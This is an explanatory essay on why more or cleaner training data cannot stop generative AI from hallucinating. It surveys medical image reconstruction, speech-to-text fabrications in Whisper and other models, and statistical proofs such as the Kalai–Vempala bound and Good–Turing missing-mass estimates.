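# Why more or better training data does not stop generative AI from hallucinating, and what safeguards in the application can do instead

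## What is a hallucination, and how does generating differ from predicting?

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new text, images or audio after training on large collections of existing examples. It includes chatbots, image generators and many current speech-to-text services. These systems sometimes produce output that looks right but is false, or that is unsupported by the material they received. Researchers call such output a hallucination or a fabrication. Hospitals now use generative systems to draft clinical notes and lawyers use them to draft briefs, where an invented drug or court case can do harm before anyone notices it. More or cleaner training data is a limited remedy, partly because of how generation works, although people often blame the data for hallucinations.

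A language model, the kind of generative system behind a chatbot, handles text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary that commonly has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Developers use text, called training data, to set the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. During pretraining, the first and largest stage, an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the model assigns a higher probability to each token that actually came next in the text. This produces a learned distribution, which gives a probability for every possible continuation of any stretch of text. In post-training, developers shape the model's behavior with narrower material, such as example answers, human ratings of replies or automatic rewards for solving a task, but neither stage gives the model a list of facts to look things up in.

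A hallucination can conflict with the input or with the world. If software summarizes a hospital stay from the patient's chart and lists a drug that the chart doesn't mention, the summary conflicts with its input. If a chatbot that was given no documents names the wrong capital of Australia, its answer conflicts with the world. Either conflict can occur without the other. A summary that copies a mistaken allergy from the chart matches its input but is false about the patient, and a program that compares summaries with charts would not catch the error. The same program would flag a summary that mentions aspirin that the patient takes but no clinician recorded, even though the statement is true.

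An omission is a different failure, in which the output leaves out relevant information, such as a penicillin allergy that appears in the chart but not in the summary. Researchers count omissions separately, which matters because a safeguard that suppresses invented text can also suppress accurate text.

Some authors prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination". In neurology, confabulation means that a patient fills a gap in memory with an invented recollection, without intending to deceive. That seems closer to what happens than "hallucination", which suggests that the software perceives something, but "hallucination" remains the more common term.

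Developers can try to reduce fabrication by changing the model's training or by using application-stage safeguards, which change the system around the model without changing its parameters. For instance, a hospital might let the software choose drugs only from a closed list, or have a pharmacist check every draft.

### A risk score and a discharge summary

Hospitals used predictive models long before generative ones. A readmission-risk model takes a few facts about a patient who is about to go home, such as her age, length of stay and number of earlier admissions, and returns a probability between 0 and 1 that she will be back within thirty days. The score can still be badly wrong, such as 5% for a woman who returns the next week, and it can be wrong more often for some groups of patients than for others. But the hospital knows beforehand that any error will be a probability that is too high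 or too low, and after thirty days it knows whether the patient came back. If 1,000 patients received a score of 20%, about 200 of them should have come back, and the hospital can check this against its records.

A language model might instead draft the same woman's discharge summary, which tells her family doctor what happened in hospital. Nobody can list the possible outputs in advance. The draft may state that she received vancomycin, or that she fell on the ward on her second night, when the chart records neither event. No single outcome after thirty days will show whether the draft was right, so someone has to check it against the chart sentence by sentence. There is also no one right answer to compare it with, because two correct summaries may share hardly a phrase. Errors are harder to spot too, because a false sentence about vancomycin reads the same as a true one, while a nurse may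 notice that a 5% score is odd for a frail patient with six recent admissions.

Generating and predicting differ more in how people use a model than in what is inside it. A language model that generates text becomes a kind of predictive tool if the surrounding software restricts its output to "yes" or "no".

### Counting constraints

In *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology*, Burger (2026) uses mathematics to contrast generating with predicting. He compares the number of constraints on a problem (conditions a solution must meet) with the number of degrees of freedom (quantities still free to vary).

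Fitting a model resembles drawing a straight line through a hundred scattered points. The line has two adjustable quantities, its slope and its height, but it has a hundred conditions to meet, one for each point. No line meets them all, so the procedure picks the one that misses by the least, and the remaining distances show how uncertain the fit is. Prediction uses the finished line to find the height at a given horizontal position. This problem has as many conditions as unknowns, so it has one answer. Generation is more like drawing a curve through three points with no rule about its shape between them. Infinitely many curves pass through all three, and each is a valid solution to the problem as posed.

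Burger locates both creativity and hallucination in the stretches of the curve between the points. Flattening the bumps completely would leave only one possible curve, so similar prompts would get similar answers and the system would lose the variety that people want from it. With very large bumps, the curve still passes through every point, but the detail between the points becomes unrealistic. Burger calls the difference between a creative answer and a hallucinated one "simply a matter of magnitude". He adds that nobody can draw a clean boundary between them because a generative model has to cover the whole distribution, whereas a predictive model can aim at the average of the data, which minimises the error. Generated outputs grow gradually odder with distance from the centre of the distribution, with no threshold at which an acceptable output becomes a fabrication.

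Burger offers this argument as a simplified analogy. Taken literally, the part about fitting fails for many modern neural networks, which have more parameters than training examples. The analogy has a more serious weakness for medical purposes, because Burger describes a hallucination as an excursion away from the average. That description fits a picture of a hand with six fingers, which he says will not fool a vigilant person, but not metformin in the discharge summary of a diabetic woman who never took it. Metformin is about the most ordinary drug such a summary could contain, which is why it appears there. The count itself still applies, because the chart fixes only part of the summary and the model produces text for the rest anyway.

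### The objection that a language model only predicts

At each step, a language model is a predictive model. It receives the text so far and returns a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. One might infer that a hallucination is a run of bad predictions, and that more data ought to cure it by improving prediction. Burger mentions this reading only briefly, but it deserves a fuller answer because it is correct for a single step.

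What changes the problem is that the steps form a chain. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. The probability of a whole output x₁, …, xₙ for a given input c is therefore a product:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Even a vocabulary small enough to list allows far too many outputs to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰⁰ possible sequences of 200 tokens, roughly a 1 followed by 940 zeros. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the readable ones are still far too numerous to list, and a great many of them fit the same chart equally well.

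Chaining also lets one wrong choice make later false statements probable. Suppose that after the words "discharged on" the model gives metformin a probability of 0.3, and the software picks it although the patient's chart doesn't list the drug. Once metformin is part of the text, "500 mg twice daily" and a remark about well-controlled blood sugar are both excellent predictions of what comes next. Each later step can be an accurate prediction of text even as it adds another false detail to the passage. At most one prediction was bad, and even the 0.3 for metformin was defensible, since many summaries of similar patients do continue with that drug.

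Then there is sampling. A risk score reports its probability and stops. A text generator has to turn its probabilities into an actual token, and usually it draws one at random in proportion to them, so that a continuation with a probability of 0.02 turns up about once in fifty drafts. A setting called temperature, T, controls the draw. The software divides the model's raw score zᵢ for each token by T before it converts the scores into probabilities:

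pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A high temperature spreads the probability more evenly across the tokens, and a low one concentrates it on the most likely token. As T approaches zero, the software picks that token every time.

Random draws are not the only cause of hallucination, because it can persist at a temperature of zero. Burger notes that temperature is hard to tune and has a weaker relation to creativity than people expected. Speech recognition offers a cleaner test. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports tests of several versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, on 42 clips of room noise with no voice in them. The software took the likeliest token at every step, with no random draw, yet the version called large-v3 still produced words on 61.9% of the clips. Removing chance leaves one output per input, which in Burger's terms restores a unique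 solution, but that uniqueness comes from the rule for picking tokens and not from the recording. A model can therefore predict text well, and the software can follow its best prediction at every step, and the result can still be a sentence that nobody spoke.

### What the scanner did not measure

With text it is hard to say exactly which part of an output the input fixed. In medical imaging one can write it down. CT and MRI scanners do not photograph the inside of the body. They collect indirect measurements, and software reconstructs an image from them. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, start from the standard equation for this:

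g = Hθ + n

Here θ is the list of pixel values that the software tries to recover, H describes what the scanner does to them, n is noise and g is the measured data. The null space of H is the set of patterns θ for which Hθ = 0. Adding one of these patterns to an image does not change the measured data.

Suppose a scanner measures only the sum of two neighbouring pixels, and the sum is 10. The pixels could be 5 and 5, or 9 and 1. Raising one pixel and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged, so that pattern lies in the null space, and the scan contains no information about the difference between the pixels. A radiographer may deliberately collect fewer measurements to shorten an MRI examination, which leaves more of the image undetermined. Bhadra and colleagues also count patterns as part of the null space if the scanner registers them too faintly to recover stably from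 noisy data.

The software has to output some image all the same, so something other than the measurement must settle the difference. That something is a prior, an assumption about what images usually look like. One common method picks the θ that minimises

C(g, Hθ) + λR(θ)

where C penalises disagreement with the scan, R penalises images that look implausible, and λ sets the balance between them. Engineers used to write R by hand, for example as a preference for smooth images. Newer methods learn the prior from training images with a neural network. If neighbouring pixels were nearly always alike in those images, the network will return 5 and 5. For a patient with a tiny bright lesion in one pixel, the true values were 9 and 1, and the lesion is gone. With a different prior and a different patient, a lesion appears where there was none. Bhadra and colleagues reserve the word hallucination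 for false structure of this kind, which comes from the prior and which the measurements could not have produced.

Comparing the finished image with the raw scan data therefore cannot expose an error that lies wholly in the null space, just as you cannot tell from a total of 10 whether the two numbers were 5 and 5 or 9 and 1. More measurements of this patient shrink the null space, whereas more training images from other patients leave its size unchanged and only improve the guess that fills it. That guess may become very good on average, but, as Bhadra and colleagues point out, a patient may have an abnormality that even a large training set does not contain.

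### Tumours added and tumours removed

Two years before that definition, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) showed in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* how a skewed prior can affect brain scans. Their models translated Flair images into T1-weighted images, another kind of MRI picture that shows the same tissue differently. They took 1,700 slices from a synthetic brain-scan collection, half with tumours and half without, and kept 300 for testing. They varied the share of tumour images among the T1 training examples from 0% to 100% in eleven steps and trained a model with each of three methods at every step, for 33 models in total. A small image classifier with 80% accuracy, rather than a doctor, judged whether each translated slice showed a tumour.

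Of the methods tested, CycleGAN went most wrong. It trains a translator to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell apart from real T1 images. If none of the real T1 examples contains a tumour, the discriminator can use a tumour to identify an image as translated, so training pushes the translator to erase it. If all of them contain one, training pushes the translator to add tumours to healthy brains. To prevent such changes, CycleGAN penalises differences between the original image and the result of translating it there and back. This penalty guarantees little, because the translator can encode the missing information elsewhere in the picture and recover it when translating back. In the test, the share of CycleGAN's outputs that the classifier labelled as tumours rose with the share of tumours in the training examples.

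A second adversarial method, which trained on matched pairs of Flair and T1 images, gave steadier classifications, although its pixel errors still shifted with the mix of training images. The third method had no discriminator and minimised the pixel-by-pixel difference from the true T1 image. This makes it a predictive model, with one best value for each pixel. It showed the least bias and failed mainly on images with tumours when its training data had contained none.

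Cohen and colleagues deliberately gave CycleGAN unpaired images with mismatched proportions of tumours, while the other two methods received matched pairs, so the experiment is not quite a clean comparison of predicting and generating. They called their opening example a caricature. They objected only to doctors reading translated images as scans, and accepted that such images might serve as extra training data for other models. The experiment does show that a translated image can look sound but indicate the wrong diagnosis. Better data would have helped here, because a training set with the right share of tumours removes the systematic bias in one direction, but it would not have helped with a disease missing from the set.

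Three years later, *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, repeated the warning. It judged image translation trained on matched pairs to be more stable, though probably not free of hallucinations, and proposed an extra training penalty for errors in regions that experts have marked, such as tumours. The networks of 2018 are long out of date, but the null-space argument does not depend on them because it concerns what the scan measured.

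### Speech that nobody spoke

A transcription model can invent words even though it works from a recording. Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022, is an example. One half of the model encodes the audio, and the other half is, as Zolkepli describes it, a language model that produces text under the influence of that encoding. When the audio contains clear speech, the influence is strong and the transcript is usually accurate. When the audio contains a pause, the encoding does little to constrain the text, so the model generates words mostly from its learned distribution.

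Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) made the problem widely known in *Careless Whisper*. They took 13,140 short segments of English interviews from AphasiaBank, an archive of recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and of a comparison group without it. They ran the segments through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May, selected those where the two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript, and reviewed these by hand. Whisper had invented text in 187 segments, 1.4% of the total. In one, the speaker had said a few words about bread and peanut butter. The April transcript added softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and the May transcript added sticks dipped in egg wash. Whisper had extended the same speech in two different ways, like two of Burger's curves through the same points.

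Across both runs, 312 transcripts contained inventions, and Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of those harmful. Some added violence. After a remark about a boy and an umbrella, for example, Whisper produced a passage about a knife and several killings. Others added names, family relationships, illnesses or phrases typical of YouTube presenters. The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed any invention that was the same in both runs. Inventions appeared in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia, against 1.2% in the comparison group. Time without speech made up 41% of the recordings of speakers with aphasia, against 15% for the comparison group. A larger share of such time made an invention more likely, as one would expect if silence does little to constrain the text.

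These results describe Whisper as it was in spring 2023. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 segments that December, 12 still produced invented text. They found none when they ran the same segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, and concluded that the problem was at that time specific to OpenAI. The test favored the competitors, since the segments had been selected because Whisper failed on them. Much of the same team later tested a different set of segments from the same archive. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, again found invented text only in Whisper, in at least 0.9% of segments, with 53 of the 56 confirmed cases from speakers with aphasia. Their transcripts date from October 2023, so they support the earlier finding but don't bring it up to date. They also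 cite a 2024 Associated Press report that a medical documentation tool built on Whisper had transcribed more than seven million doctor visits.

Models from other companies also invent text, contrary to the earlier conclusion that only OpenAI had the problem. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people listen to 3,611 clips from company earnings calls and mark invented text in the output of seven models, three of them from Nvidia and unrelated to Whisper. All seven invented text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that two newer speech models, Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, produced text for about a quarter of noise-only files. General-purpose models also invent text. *HalluAudio* (2026) reports that, for a clip with no intelligible speech, GPT-4o-Audio-Preview produced a line about rising tuition costs and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced one about a movie. *Mega-ASR* (2026), by developers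 of a competing model, shows a single case in which Gemini 3 Pro turned a distant voice into fluent text unrelated to what the speaker had said.

The most recent comparison is *Beyond Word Error Rate* by Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), who work for a dictation software company. In October and early November 2026, they ran ten clips without speech through OpenAI's hosted systems. Whisper-1, which transcribes finished recordings, produced text for all ten, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching." OpenAI's realtime version of Whisper produced no text for any of them.

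| Test | System | Audio | Clips with invented text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | Whisper, spring 2023 | 13,140 interview segments | 1.4% |
| Mei and colleagues | Whisper, October 2023 | Interview segments | At least 0.9% |
| Barański and colleagues | Seven models | 3,611 deliberately hard clips of real speech | 21.4% to 43.8%, by model |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | Qwen3-ASR | Noise only | 25.2% |
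| Zolkepli | Whisper large-v3 | 42 clips of room noise | 61.9% |
| Mansoor and colleagues | Whisper-1, autumn 2026 | 10 clips without speech | 10 of 10 |
| Mansoor and colleagues | OpenAI's realtime Whisper, autumn 2026 | The same 10 clips | 0 of 10 |

This table is not a reliable ranking, because the rates depend on the audio and on what counts as invented text. Barański and colleagues chose clips on which the seven models disagreed most, so their figures do not describe ordinary use. If a lone full stop counts as invented text, Zolkepli's 61.9% becomes 100%. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to 20 models and many kinds of recording, using another AI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the errors. For Whisper large-v3, it found inventions in 0.3% of audiobook clips, 4.5% of medical conversations and 15.4% of recordings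 from the US Supreme Court. Across the Whisper models examined, the rate was strongly correlated with how much the test audio differed from clean audiobook speech. The sorting was imperfect (GPT-4o mini agreed with a human judge 60% of the time, and two human judges agreed with each other 71% of the time), but that is unlikely to explain differences this large. Training data that resembles the audio in use would presumably narrow the gap, but would not close it if speech models behave as language models do. Kalai and Vempala proved in 2024 that a language model with well-calibrated probabilities must produce some falsehoods even when its training data is entirely true.

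When nothing in the audio constrained the text, the models mostly invented typical phrases, which is evidence against Burger's picture of hallucinations as outliers. Barański and colleagues found that, on average, ten stock phrases made up 55% of a model's invented output. Among the most common were "you", "thank you" and "okay", which people often say on recordings.

Developers have since reduced the problem by intervening inside the model. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, adjusted Whisper large-v3's internal signals while it ran and cut its hallucination rate on audio without speech from 86.88% to 27.33%. Zolkepli trained large-v3 further on clips without speech, for which the right output is nothing, and clips in which someone speaks the stock phrases. This cut the rate on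 room noise from 61.9% to 2.4%, but the model still produced words on 47.8% of real recordings without a voice, down from 99.9%. The clips with real speech were essential. An earlier Malay version of Whisper, trained with added non-speech audio but without clips of spoken stock phrases, produced words on only 16.7% of the room-noise clips. However, it recovered only 41.1% of phrases that someone had spoken, against 69.8% for the original large-v3.

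One safeguard in the application involves the same trade-off. Many dictation products use a voice activity detector, a small program that discards audio it classifies as silence before it reaches the model. Mansoor and colleagues tested this with their own installation of Whisper large-v3. Without filtering, the model output a stray full stop or a "so" for six of the ten silent clips. With Silero, a popular detector, it output nothing for any of them. But Silero also classified much whispered speech as silence, and the error rate on whispered dictation rose from 10.1% to 51.4%, mostly because 44.6% of the words were missing. Another detector, TEN, kept that error rate at 10.7%, but the model still output text for two of the ten silent clips.

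## Why would a model trained only on true statements still produce false ones?

Training text contains myths, jokes and plain mistakes, and language models repeat some of them. Cleaning the text would prevent those errors, but not all fabrication. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, a language model will fabricate even if every statement in its training data is true. The proof starts from a method for estimating how much a sample has missed, which Alan Turing devised and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953.

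### What a sample has missed

Suppose a biologist nets 100 butterflies in a forest, and 12 of them are the only ones of their species in the net. Good and Turing's method uses that share, 12%, as the estimated chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species she hasn't caught yet.

To see why, imagine that she sets aside one of the 100 at random and checks whether its species occurs among the other 99. For 12 of the 100 it does not, so the chance of finding no match is 12%. Catching another butterfly is nearly the same situation, except that she compares it with 100 butterflies instead of 99, so the chance that its species is new is also about 12%. She can estimate this chance, which statisticians call the missing mass, without knowing which species live in the forest or how common each one is. For a sample of size n, the error of the estimate is roughly on the scale of 1/√n.

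The reasoning about butterflies also applies to statements in a body of text. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday, a fact that probably appears nowhere else. If half of the collected posts about lunches contain a fact that appears only once, then about half of the lunch posts people write next will contain a fact missing from the collected text.

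### The Kalai–Vempala bound

Kalai and Vempala made the conditions as favourable to the model as they could. The training documents are independent draws from one unchanging source, each contains at most one fact, and every fact is true. The model generates documents with no prompt to mislead it. The facts are arbitrary, meaning that no rule connects them, so knowing what one person had for lunch doesn't help predict what another had. There are far more false statements of this kind than true ones, and all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true.

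They also need the model to be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. For a generator, calibration compares how often it produces a statement with how often that statement occurs in the source of the training text. The model is calibrated if, for every probability z, the statements it produces with probability z have an average probability of z in the source.

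A calibrated model's probabilities can be right on average over a group of statements without being right for any one of them. Suppose the training data never gives an obscure woman's birthday, and the model assigns a probability of 1/365 to each of the 365 possible dates. The average probability matches the share of statements that are true, although 364 of the 365 are false.

The main argument then takes only a few steps. Some share of the source, the missing mass, consists of facts that the training data lacks. A calibrated model has to put about the same share of its own probability on statements that the training data lacks. Almost all of those statements are false, and nothing in the data separates the few true ones from the rest. So almost all of that probability lands on falsehoods, and the model fabricates at about the rate of the missing mass, which the one-off facts estimate. With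 at least 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × |F|/|H| − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and M is the number of facts that appear in exactly one document, divided by n. |F| and |H| are the numbers of possible true and false statements. Miscalibration measures how far the model is from being calibrated, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose half of ten million documents each contain a fact that appears in no other, and possible false statements outnumber true ones by a million to one. A perfectly calibrated model will then produce falsehoods at least 49.7% of the time.

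Nobody could raise this lower bound much without further assumptions, because Kalai and Vempala describe a nearly calibrated learner whose hallucination rate never exceeds M. The learner, which would be useless as a chatbot, memorises the facts in the training data and spreads the probability M evenly over everything else.

### Why pretraining favours calibration

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x) over real text, where p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text x. The loss is high when real text gets a low probability. Suppose a certain group of outputs makes up 70% of real text but only 60% of what the model generates. Multiplying the model's probabilities for the whole group by a number slightly above 1, and scaling the rest down to compensate, would lower the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*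 (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that for certain groups the gap between the two percentages equals the slope of the loss under this rescaling. At a minimum the slope is zero, so the model generates outputs from such a group as often as they occur in real text.

This holds for any model flexible enough to make such an adjustment, as large neural networks presumably are. The direct evidence is narrower. OpenAI's calibration charts show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Choosing among four answers differs from generating statements freely, and Kalai and Vempala concede that their notion of calibration is too hard to compute for many models.

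Developers can lower the hallucination rate below the bound in post-training, but the model then stops being a calibrated predictor of text. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their paper's title as a proof that hallucination is inevitable.

### From generating to checking

The 2024 proof covers only arbitrary facts and doesn't account for questions or for answers such as "I don't know". Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues at OpenAI removed both restrictions in the 2025 paper, with an argument that covers errors of every kind. They compare generating text with the simpler task of deciding whether a finished output is valid.

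Let V be the set of valid outputs and E the set of plausible but erroneous ones, with |V| and |E| members. The test for the simpler task is a mixture. Half of its examples come from the training text, all of it valid, and half are random picks from E. Any language model can take this test if one labels an output "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and "error" otherwise. Write err_iiv for the share of examples that end up with the wrong label ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and err for the share of the model's own output that falls in E. Then

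err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last symbol, δ, is the calibration gap, the difference between the share of real text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it. In the example, those shares are 70% and 60%, so δ is 0.10.

The proof shows that both kinds of wrong label imply errors in what the model generates. Suppose first that a fraction f of all the errors in E gets the label "valid". Each of them has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least f of the model's output. Now suppose that a fraction v of the real text gets the label "error" because its probability is too low. Given the gap δ, at least v − δ of the model's output must also lie below the threshold. At most |V|/|E| of the output can be both valid and below the threshold, since there are only |V| valid outputs and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest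 of the output below the threshold must be errors. Together, the two amounts give an error rate of at least f + v − |V|/|E| − δ, where f + v is twice err_iiv because each half of the test counts for half of the score.

If a model gives properly spelled sentences much higher probabilities than misspelled ones, err_iiv is close to zero for spelling, and the inequality doesn't imply that the model must make spelling mistakes. In practice, models rarely make them. For people who never appear in the training data, no method can label a stated birthday as right or wrong better than chance, so err_iiv is close to 1/2 and nearly every birthday the model states for them will be wrong.

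The inequality also explains errors that missing facts don't cause. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and reliably found the single D. The two models probably had similar training data, so Kalai and colleagues attribute the error to the model rather than the data. They give a clearer example from the 1980s and 1990s, when common language models chose each word based only on the two before it. Such a model has no way to determine whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" is too far back. If the "she" and "he" sentences are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

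### Birthdays, with numbers

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues turn the inequality into a figure that depends on the training data. Each prompt c asks for one fact, such as somebody's birthday, and has one correct answer, which chance has picked from a list of possible answers. The training text may answer the question correctly or reply "I don't know", and both count as valid. E_c is the set of wrong answers to c. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number N of training examples. With at least 99% probability,

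err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The 2 appears because each prompt has two valid replies, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any prompt. The third term accounts for random variation in a finite sample.

Suppose that N is 100 million, that 20% of the examples give a birthday found nowhere else in the data, and that the model is perfectly calibrated, so that δ is 0. Each birthday has 364 wrong dates, which makes the second term 2/364, or 0.0055. The natural logarithm of 100 million is 18.42, so the third term is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 0.0146. Then

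err ≥ 0.200 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 ≈ 0.180

At least 18% of the model's replies will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model comes close to this minimum, with an error rate of at most sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N, about 20.1% here. With a million examples the guaranteed minimum falls to 7.7%, and with ten thousand the formula for the minimum gives a negative number. The guarantee gets weaker as the dataset shrinks, but a smaller dataset does not make the model more truthful.

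The theorem holds even if the model correctly recalls every fact that it saw once. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), a later version of the work, describes the calibrated model behind the 20.1% figure. That model memorises every birthday in the data and picks a random date for everyone else, so all of its errors concern people whose birthdays are missing. The number of birthdays that appear only once matters because it indicates how many are missing, as the twelve butterflies did. A real model may also fail to retain facts that it saw once, which would add to the total errors.

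Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday three times, instructing it to answer only if the date was known. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since he was born in autumn.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that removing errors from the training text and including "I don't know" replies would not resolve most hallucinations, even though such replies count as valid. The theorem suggests that this is because a calibrated model declines to answer as often as the writers of its training text did, and those writers may have known facts that are missing from its data. If people who write about a certain singer nearly always state her birthday, the calibrated model will nearly always state one too, whether or not the true date was in the part of the text that it learned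 from.

A larger corpus does not necessarily have a lower singleton rate, because it also brings new facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, the share of items that occur exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

### Why anything new is probably false

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that a model in the Kalai–Vempala setting can be forced to hallucinate even if it isn't calibrated. Hallucination depends instead on what they call innovation, the probability that a model puts on statements outside its training data. Since all the training data in this setting is true, a model can hallucinate only if it innovates. They also proved that a model that innovates at all will almost certainly hallucinate.

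Write g(U) for the innovation rate, where U is the set of statements that the training data lacks, and g(H) for the hallucination rate. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements, and let ε be the risk that the guarantee fails. Das and Srivastava show that, with probability at least 1 − ε,

g(H) ≥ g(U) × (1 − K/(ε|U|))

Suppose there are at most 1,000 true statements, a million statements are missing from the data, and 10% of what the model produces is new. For a risk of 5%, the bracket equals 1 − 1,000/(0.05 × 1,000,000), or 0.98. At least 9.8% of the model's output is then false, which is nearly all of the 10% that is new.

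A second bound is weaker but holds with even higher probability. A model that spreads its probability over many new statements puts most of it on false ones, because false statements are so numerous. If it instead concentrates on a few new statements, those are probably false too, because nothing in the data helped to pick them. Either way, g(H) is at least g(U)/(K + 1), with probability at least 1 − K/|U|. In the example, the hallucination rate is at least about 0.01%, with 99.9% probability.

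Neither formula contains the size of the training corpus. In one version of the Kalai–Vempala bound, the error term grew with the corpus until the bound guaranteed nothing, so enough data might still have brought hallucination to zero. Kalai and Vempala needed an extra assumption to rule that out. Das and Srivastava ruled it out without one, so more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination while a model still innovates.

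The result allows the hallucination rate to fall steadily as data accumulates, but not to reach zero. The bounds give hallucination as a share of innovation, and a larger corpus can reduce innovation by including statements that would otherwise have been new. In this setting, only a model that never goes beyond its data avoids hallucination entirely.

Das and Srivastava tested the idea on very small models, which choose each word based on up to six preceding words, after training them on about 2,350 short customer reviews. The share of new sentences closely tracked the share of bad sentences. But the human and AI judges decided only whether a text could be a review, so the experiment mostly measured gibberish and provides little evidence about false claims in fluent text.

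### When unseen statements are not equally likely to be true

All of these bounds on arbitrary facts assume that the training data doesn't help distinguish unseen truths from unseen falsehoods. The exact version in the 2024 proof, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, fails even for birthdays. Once the data gives a woman's birthday as 4 May, the other 364 dates are false for her, while any date remains possible for a man the data never mentions. Kalai and Vempala allow for this by letting some unseen statements be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one, which multiplies one error term by r. If the data covers half of the people, r is about 2 for birthdays, which hardly changes the result.

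The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true fails badly in science. Chemists can often tell a promising formula from a hopeless one before anybody has made the material. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that if the assumption held, no learning method could make discoveries except by extraordinary luck. Yet AI models do make them. In one of the paper's examples, an AI model contributed in 2026 to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra.

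Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a frontier of statements that the data makes plausible but does not settle. If the new statements a model draws from the frontier have an average chance γ of being true, the model can expect γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for each hallucination there, which is one at γ = 0.5 and nine at γ = 0.9. Facts that appear only once in the data can now help, because the missing mass that leads to falsehoods also contains the discoveries. In their experiments, models trained on more of these one-off facts found more materials and DNA edits that worked. Without the strict assumption, a model that goes beyond its data will be right more often than the original theorem allows, but it will still be wrong some of the time.

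That trade-off may suit a chemist, who can test ten candidates and discard nine, but it is much less suitable for a discharge summary, where a plausible guess such as metformin is still a fabrication if the chart does not support it.

In *No Free Lunch*, Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024) examine what a learner can achieve without any assumptions about the facts. A developer might have to choose between two finished models, one that generates only truths and one that generates only falsehoods. If the truthful training data contains nothing that either model would produce, the data cannot show which is which. Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for a less contrived case in which the data does overlap with both models. For any amount of data, there is a possible world in which the learner picks the wrong model more than a third of the time, and that model produces only falsehoods.

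A learner that only repeats its training examples avoids false statements, but it never generalises. Wu and colleagues show that a learner can generalise without producing false statements if it starts with suitable built-in knowledge of what the set of facts can look like, for example that the facts follow one of a limited family of rules. They connect this to post-training, in which human feedback adds information about truth that a collection of true sentences does not contain.

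### Facts outside the bound

Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear many times in its training text, and models do rarely get the capital of a country wrong. They put books and articles in the same class, since a published title usually appears in several catalogues, reference lists and web pages. Yet invented references were among the most notorious hallucinations when they wrote. They suggest a different cause for these, which is that the models lacked the capacity to store so many titles. Much-cited court cases presumably belong in this class too, so the theorem would not explain why a system invents a precedent.

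Facts that follow from a rule are also exempt. Training documents may not state that 572 is less than 120,523, but a model that has learned to compare numbers can still state this correctly. When models fail at arithmetic, the cause is the model or its training method, not the singleton rate.

A third exemption, which matters for medicine, is summarising a document that the model has in its input. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that fabrications must occur in this case, because a checker could in principle compare the output with the source and discard whatever lacks support. Their bound applies to questions that the model answers from its training alone, so it does not show that a system that drafts discharge summaries from charts must invent anything.

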